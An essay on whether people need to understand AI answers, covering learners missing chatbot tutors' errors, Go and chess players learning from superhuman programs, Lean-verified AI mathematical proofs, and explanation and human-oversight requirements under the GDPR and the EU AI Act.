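A student who reads a chatbot's explanations may learn its mistakes, which are hard for a beginner to spot. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in the answers of a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting errors.

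*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from Stevens Institute of Technology, found that participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest that most did not notice. The study was not a fully randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

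Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works badly for people who know little about the subject or misunderstand it, and the chatbot's errors hurt participants with less prior knowledge more. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

The Turkish students carried little of GPT-4's faulty reasoning into their exam, but they had mostly copied from it. A wrong explanation may do the most harm to students who take it seriously. Unlike people who get outcome feedback after every case, these students may not discover the error until someone marks their work.

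*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students would probably notice from those they probably wouldn't. If the feedback rejects "0.30€" because the expected answer was "30 cents", most students will see that they were right. They are less likely to notice the error when a fluent explanation treats an ordinal variable as if its categories had no order. This is the researchers' own judgment, which they did not test on students.

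In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two remedies. Shorter replies helped learners catch errors that involved a logical fallacy. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, and so couldn't show learners which answers to doubt, led them to accept fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

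### Feeling that you understand

Students can also fail to notice that they haven't learned much. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, but they hadn't. Walker and colleagues describe a similar result from Kreijkes and colleagues, who had 344 English pupils study two texts. The pupils preferred a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

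Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people feel they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, had people rate their understanding of such devices before and after writing out an explanation, and the second ratings were lower. A clear explanation from a chatbot could create the same false confidence, because following an argument can feel much like being able to produce it.

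A teacher can use the same procedure to test for the illusion. After reading the chatbot's explanation, the student rates her understanding, puts the text away, explains the idea in her own words and rates herself again. If her rating drops, she had probably overestimated what she knew. Her explanation also shows the teacher what she can do without the text.

Asking for a prediction is quicker and easier to mark. A programmer who has read about Trio could predict that if someone leaves out "await" before a step that needs it, the step won't run and Python will print a warning. A programmer who only followed the explanation may not know this.

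Bastani and colleagues didn't test their students this way, so the overconfidence may have had a simpler cause. Anyone whose practice score had more than doubled would expect to do well in the exam.

People who learn with AI can sometimes judge accurately how much they have learned. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how much access to AI had changed their test scores, and their estimates were close to the measured effect. Students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

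### Teachers who use AI

Teachers have to judge an AI's answers too, for example when it suggests a grade or warns that a student is falling behind. Reasons or a confidence score might help them, but there is very little direct evidence. Walker and colleagues summarise 12 studies of AI for educators, and none of the summaries mentions comparing teachers who saw reasons or confidence scores with teachers who saw only the AI's answer.

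The closest evidence on marking comes from Lu and colleagues, who had 11 teaching assistants mark economics essays. When an AI suggested comments that the assistants could adopt, edit or discard, they gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and the feedback was better. Students who received this feedback wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test.

In another trial, some of the 874 American teachers received AI summaries of their classes' work, which pointed out common gaps and students who might need support. These teachers' students started and completed more assignments, but their scores didn't improve. Holstein and colleagues had earlier given eight teachers smart glasses that showed in real time how each student was doing. The teachers gave struggling students more of their attention, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed.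 Neither trial tested whether teachers could tell a correct warning from a false one.

Teachers may also accept what a chatbot gives them. Sungu and colleagues gave a group of Turkish teachers a chatbot for a semester, and the teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they changed very little. Their students became less motivated, and exam scores fell among students whose teachers had been less effective to begin with.

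Teachers probably need different information to judge an AI's grades than to judge its warnings. If an AI marks an essay down for not defining inflation, the teacher can look for the definition, so knowing the AI's reasons should help her catch a wrong grade. She can't check a forecast that a student will fail, but she may know that the student missed three weeks through illness. She could see from a list of the data behind the forecast whether the system had already counted those weeks.

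Researchers could test the first of these ideas fairly cheaply by mixing wrong grades with right ones and showing teachers either the grade alone, the grade with a confidence score, or the grade with reasons. They would then count how many wrong grades each group corrected and how many right ones it changed.

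## Must people understand solutions they could not have found?

Teachers can usually do the exercises they set, so they can judge an AI's answer by working it out themselves. Professional Go players lost that option in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Programs now play better than any human, so a player who sees one make an odd-looking move can't settle whether it is good by thinking harder. Players also can't consult a program during a match, so trusting its moves won't help them unless they learn from those moves.

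### Go players after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose a move and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually made. The quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

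By this measure, professionals barely improved in 66 years. Their scores then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. They also began to depart from previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game.

The researchers suggest that this novelty helped to improve decisions. Before the programs arrived, the move that first made a game new scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 lower, because these moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. But each game has only one such move among the 60 or so that the researchers examined, so these moves can't directly account for much of the overall gain.

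Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' favourite moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by move 21 almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when their opponent was the first to depart from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, the rise in novelty hardly changed, so players weren't just repeating openings that a program had already found.

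These records can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it likely. They cover only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo was also used to rate the moves, so a player who had learned its mistakes would score well for them. Even so, the players probably learned something general about Go, which is knowledge of the problem. Nothing in the study suggests they knew how a program had calculated any particular move.

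### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

Go players worked out for themselves what to learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess concepts in AlphaZero's network that people didn't have, and to teach them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many familiar human concepts could be read from its network.

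AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it preferred in a position with lines it had rejected. For each position in a line, the network computes an internal list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line a higher weighted total, v·z, at each step. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the preferred line produced (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while a rejected one produced (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The weights (1, 0) would separate them, because only the first number differs at each step. The real lists are far longer, and the method favours weights that are mostly zero, so that each set picks out one idea. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it prevents something, the weights should instead give the rejected line the higher total.

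To decide where to look, they fed the network 17,184 positions and counted the independent patterns in its responses to AlphaZero's games and to grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games produced more patterns in two late layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different chess network. Human concepts such as control of the centre were recognisable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

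Most of the weights found this way could be meaningless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They also trained another AI on positions that illustrated the concept, to test whether it was teachable. If the concept was real, the second AI should improve at such positions faster than it would if trained on examples chosen by random weights.

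In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and attack the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them, and they roughly describe this one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

Schut and colleagues then ran what they call a preliminary study with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve some positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying.

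That is encouraging but limited evidence. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, and nobody checked whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. World champions may be the only people close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from its moves alone. If so, the result is a poor guide to what other people could learn from a system far more capable than they are.

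Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned without written explanations. They worked out the pattern themselves from well-chosen examples, which suits a game where even the researchers struggled to put the idea into words.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A chess position rarely comes with a proof that one move is best, but in mathematics people can be certain that an answer is right before anyone understands it. Lean, the best-known proof checker, reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how long or badly written the proof is, or who or what wrote it.

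But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a company asks for proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and someone writes the formal requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and make sure the file doesn't include as an assumption what it was supposed to prove. This takes knowledge of the problem, but usually far less work than reading the proof.

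Ordinary mathematical writing has no such protection. In a post that skybrian copied, a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes having two chatbots write an exposition of some classic papers. A Lean-based tool then found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims. The mathematician checked again and agreed that the text was wrong.

### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

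The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much a checked proof can leave out. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each about three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, a better method might take 1.3ⁿ or even 1.01ⁿ steps, but the number would still grow exponentially. For years, researchers proved theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this other problem is hard too".

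On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it, with a Lean proof. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, *Podcast about the Topic*), the algorithm's number of steps grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This eventually falls below any exponential in n.

Getting the formal statement right was a serious task here. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a post from June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow complained that the field is "very messy to formulate technically" and that no AI would give him a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's Lean file. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. That bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so the Lean proof establishes the refutation but not exactly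 how fast the algorithm is.

Szeider also worked out how large an input must be before the algorithm beats exhaustive search, which the paper doesn't say. The version that achieves the paper's main bound only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The hypothesis is false and the theorems that assumed it have lost their support, but nobody can solve a real 3-SAT problem any faster. A company that read only the certified statement might reasonably have expected a better scheduling program.

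Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof adds little certainty to a theorem that Lean has already checked, but it shows which parts of the original argument were unnecessary. That helps people see what made the result possible.

### Three points that land in the same place

The Jacobian conjecture is a case where checking was easy and understanding took more work. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, points very close together land in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, polynomials can also undo the whole map, so no two points anywhere land in the same place.

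In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable, Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with pen and paper. For the second point, u is −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared the same day. These checks removed what little doubt there was about the algebra. In Fok and Weld's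 terms, the answer was easy to verify, like a path drawn through a maze.

The counterexample still looked like a miracle, because the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, and every one of them cancels. Terence Tao set out to explain why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog *What's new* that reworks an explanation other mathematicians had found.

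The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q to get a cubic. If the cubic has roots 0, 1 and 2, L can have any one of them and Q the other two. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, just as three points land in the same place. But someone who already has one pair and changes the cubic slightly can still tell which root belongs to L, because the roots move only a little and can't swap places. So the multiplication can be undone near a known pair but not overall, which is the property a counterexample must have.

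The pairs (L, Q) still form a space with too many dimensions, and a suitable slice of it has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao considers three kinds of slice and finds that only one kind works. He can show by calculation that it works, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason.

So the explanation is incomplete, but it shows why three points collide and where in this construction to look for more examples, which the formula alone does not. Mathematicians could also ask whether a similar trick works in two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different route and explained less. They explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

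### Learning to read an alien proof

Most AI-generated proofs are much harder to check by hand than that formula. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from a model that had spent about three hours on each of some 4,000 open problems. Some came with Lean proofs. Aaronson wrote the next day that people apparently understood almost none of the results yet. OpenAI later withdrew one, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

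One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of equations that each fix the difference between two variables, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, complained on the first evening that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help.

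Moshkovitz spent the next few weeks on the proof with several colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month she was giving talks on it. Lean had already established that the conjecture was true. Moshkovitz could now explain that the main innovation was a new kind of code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and show how it fits into the rest of the argument. She also identified parts of the proof that might be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic that behaves as if it were linear.

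Not everyone finds it worthwhile to understand an AI's solution. *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved. The researcher decided it would be easier to prove the result afresh than to follow the AI's proof, which introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. Knowing which way the problem would turn out still helped.

Sometimes the people who publish an AI's idea work to understand it first. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas to an AI and described their own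 part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. They could hardly have simplified the argument without understanding it, so they could answer readers' questions about the proof.

Anthropic had arranged something similar in October, when it let Virginia Williams and Josh Alman write up two algorithms that depended on a crucial idea from its model, and paid them for the work. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches, because releasing raw proofs starts a race to explain them that earns the winners little credit, while arranging for mathematicians to write them up lets a company choose who presents its results.

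### Is a certified answer enough?

For many purposes, people can use a correct solution without understanding it. Someone laying cable needs the cheapest network, not the proof that the algorithm finds it. Mathematicians also rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a Lean proof is a better reason to do so than a colleague's reputation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, although he has yet to digest it. He could already use the theorem in his next paper.

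People who think understanding is still necessary mostly want it for solving later problems. Yuen could already see that the proof starts where his own paper left off and uses new tricks to get past the limits of his method. Those tricks might work on other problems, but just being told that the theorem is true wouldn't reveal them. Aaronson makes the same argument about all 372 papers. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find new uses for them, some practical.

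He also concedes that AI models could do the understanding and applying as well. That objection is quite strong for the narrow task of extending a proof. A system that can find an alien construction for one conjecture may well reuse it for the next, and Lean can check that result too. Moshkovitz used AI to read the proof, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss his explanation and confirm some of the calculations. Nobody has shown that a person must understand these results to extend them.

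The reply is weaker when applied to choosing problems. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". The group added that mathematicians must be free to ask their own questions and to explore directions that were not chosen to show what an AI can do. An AI could suggest questions too, but Lean cannot certify that a question is worth asking.

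It can't detect a badly chosen question either. Many people were interested in the Exponential Time Hypothesis because they wanted to know whether 3-SAT is hard in practice. Its refutation had no bearing on that for any input a computer could hold, but someone had to look inside the algorithm to find this out. Szeider had to know what people would want from such an algorithm and where to look for the problem, but he didn't need to judge whether the proof was correct or follow every step of it. An AI might have calculated the threshold just as well if asked, but the person asking would have needed to suspect that there was one.

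### Producing more and understanding less

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may "produce more but understand less" without noticing. Someone who uses an AI's accurate predictions may overestimate how well they understand the thing it predicts, much as people overestimate how well they understand a zip. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the AI's methods. And they may take an AI's results as neutral, although its designers and data favour some points of view. If a whole field adopts the same tools, it could lose the variety of approaches that would have exposed its mistakes.

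The mathematicians' reaction in October partly answers the first of these worries, since few of them seem to have overestimated how well they understood the proofs. Moshkovitz, Yuen and Aaronson all said openly that they, or people in general, did not yet understand them. A proof checker may make this honesty easier, because a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without pretending to follow the argument. Most sciences have no separate way to certify an answer, so a researcher who wants to defend an AI's prediction is under more pressure to find a story that explains it.

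Go offers some evidence against the fear that AI will make people's ideas more uniform. Since professionals began using Go programs, their games have departed from earlier ones after fewer moves. If they had all copied the same few openings from the programs, their games would have followed earlier ones for longer. But a scientific field can take much longer to discover that it has copied a bad idea than a Go player, who soon loses to someone with a better one.

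The worry about neglected hypotheses is harder to answer. OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already stated precisely, and the release does not cover questions that nobody has yet stated that way. Before 1960, for example, the question "which problems are hard for a computer?" was too vague to settle with a proof. Researchers had to decide what "hard" should mean before they could state the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Szeider's calculation is a reason to wonder whether they should now define "hard" differently.

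## Are there reasons to require understanding apart from better results?

Mathematicians can use a certified theorem without reading its proof and without wronging anyone. But someone who is refused a loan by a bank or kept in jail by a court may feel entitled to know why, no matter how accurate the model behind the decision is. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want such decisions to be understandable even when that doesn't improve them.

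### Readable models and tested models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can understand. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its developer keeps the formula secret, but a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests just as well.

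Rudin thinks readable models are rarely less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models let the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

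This argument is persuasive for bail and credit, but less so elsewhere. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have brought major gains with images, and hopes to build some readability into them. Nobody has a readable model that could replace the language models that programmers and doctors now consult. Readable models don't guarantee better decisions either, since people who could read the formula for apartment prices were no better at catching its large mistakes.

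Rudin also argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so Rudin concludes that people can't trust it. But this applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A statement about one case can be exactly right. If a bank says that an applicant would have got the loan with €5,000 more income, anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the income and running the model again.

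The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never insisted on understanding how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, because they had evidence that it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital should care more about an AI tool's accuracy in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it.

The comparison with aspirin is a good argument about how to choose a tool, although aspirin stays the same for years and a developer may replace a model every few months. It is less useful for deciding what a hospital or bank owes the person affected by its decision. Pain relief is enough for a patient who takes aspirin, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the rejection was justified.

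Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) base trust on the reliability of the process that produces an answer. Tests, a good track record and expert knowledge can all show that a process is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. They add that a reliable answer doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do. But a process can be reliable for one purpose and not for another. The bone-age tool, for example, had done well at telling normal cases from abnormal ones, which was little help to Dr. D.

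Hatherley and colleagues defend after-the-fact explanations against critics such as Rudin. They point out that human experts often don't describe the process that led to their judgments, yet other people rely on the reasons they give. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how a tool's answer would change if the patient's data were different, as Wang and Yin found in one study. Doctors can also justify their decisions by combining the explanation with information about who built the tool, how they tested it and where it fails.

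The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. If a colleague says that the wrist bones look immature, another doctor can look at the wrist, and it hardly matters whether that was what the colleague noticed first. A heatmap rarely gives a reason that anyone can check this way. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanations looked reassuring even for models that had never been trained. Their defence also focuses mainly on helping doctors, and the people affected by a decision may need something else.

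### What the person affected needs to know

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, the EU's Court of Justice reports in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her credit standing insufficient. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

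What such a customer needs to know depends on what she wants to do. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision used.

To contest the refusal, the customer first needs to know what data the agency had about her. Mistakes can be common when a model uses many facts. COMPAS uses more than 130 for each defendant, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms with three facts.

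If a company refuses a customer because an agency's model predicts that she won't pay, she also needs a reason she can dispute. If the company had refused her because she owed it money, it could have shown her the unpaid bill, and nobody would need to know how the model worked. But nobody can check in advance whether she will pay. She can dispute only the data and how the agency used them, so she needs to know more about the model than someone who can check whether its answer is right.

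A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs more than a justification. A low income may be a good reason to refuse her, even if the model would have accepted her with less debt. She needs a true statement about how the model behaves, though she doesn't need to know its inner workings. The agency can get such a statement by changing her data and rerunning the model. But the statement may mention only one of several ways to qualify, and it may stop being true when the agency updates the model.

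Assigning responsibility mostly requires records of what people did, such as who chose the tool, how they tested it and what the decision-maker could see. How the model works matters if it is unclear what went wrong. In Allegheny County, someone had to trace the faulty risk scores to the software before anyone could say that the hotline workers were not to blame. Engineers can investigate such faults afterwards, so the worker and the family don't need to understand the model at the time of the decision.

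Unfair grounds are hard to detect from an explanation of a single decision. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a program that doesn't. An explanation could therefore match the program's predictions and still be false about how it made them.

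An auditor can find out whether a model uses a forbidden fact by inspecting its inputs, or by changing only that fact and seeing whether the answers change. A model that isn't given race may still refuse one racial group more often than other people with similar finances, perhaps because of where the group's members live. The auditor can discover this by comparing many decisions, without examining the model's inner workings. People then have to decide whether the rule behind the difference is fair. Rudin has a strong case for readable models here, because judges, defendants and voters can argue about three rules on age and past crimes but not about millions of numbers in a network.

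### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled the Austrian customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision. In case C-203/22, an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that meant in practice.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

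The ruling therefore requires a faithful explanation but not a readable model. If a language model were given only the fact that the agency had refused her and wrote a plausible justification, that justification would not describe a procedure anyone had applied.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds duties for two groups of systems it classes as high-risk. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, including credit. The second covers products that already have their own safety rules, and AI systems used as safety components in them. The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* give the current wording of the main provisions on understanding. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed most of the high-risk rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

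| | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Organisations using the system must be able to interpret its output, and must get instructions that state its accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The same dates |
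| Article 86 | People who consider that a decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation | Formally since 2 August 2026, but in practice from 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 has two dates because no system counts as high-risk until the rules that define the category apply. The Commission explained this effect of delaying those rules in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the draft that the Council of the EU circulated.

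If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model without meeting the new requirements, but it would still have to follow the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

None of the three articles requires a model that people can read. Article 13 always requires information about a system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it, but it requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". It therefore puts more weight on knowing when a system errs than on knowing why it gave a particular answer.

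Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would include a loan officer's own reasons. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give people this right. Since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions, Article 86 should matter most when a person decides with an AI system's help. But it covers only uses listed in Annex III, so it probably wouldn't help a patient whose doctor had used a bone-age tool sold as a medical device.

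BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that apply the Court's standard to Article 86 as well. In its view, an explanation must give people enough information to recognise a possible violation of their rights and decide whether to complain. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked.

### An overseer who can't catch errors

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do their job and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a company might satisfy much of its wording with an overseer who rarely catches any.

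Supporters of such rules can reply that overseers also do other things, such as noticing when a system starts to behave strangely, refusing to use it on an unsuitable case, or switching it off. Oversight is also only one safeguard among several. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and robustness. People also sometimes make up for a system's faults, as the hotline workers did when they had access to the correct records. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend cognitive forcing, such as making people judge a case before seeing the system's answer, though it has had mixed results.

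Critics doubt that telling people about automation bias will protect them from it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time an overseer has for each case. The 2026 amendment also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

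An overseer can even make decisions worse, as clinicians did in the studies where their overrides of the AI were wrong more often than right. A system with such an overseer formally has human oversight, but the people affected would be better off without that oversight.

If the overseer is there to catch wrong answers, this seems unlikely to satisfy the purpose of Article 14. The supporters' case is stronger if the overseer is there to stop a system that has broken down. A company could test its overseers by mixing old cases with known answers into their work, including some the system got wrong, and counting how often they were right to overrule it.

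Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to check the answer itself for one use, identifying someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU and national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two people don't need to understand the software, but they may well make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photographs.

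An explanation that doesn't help an overseer catch an error may still help the person affected point it out. A loan officer who sees only a score and an application may have no way to tell that the score is wrong. If the applicant learns which data the bank used and tells the officer that one of the debts belongs to someone else, the officer can check that and reverse the decision.
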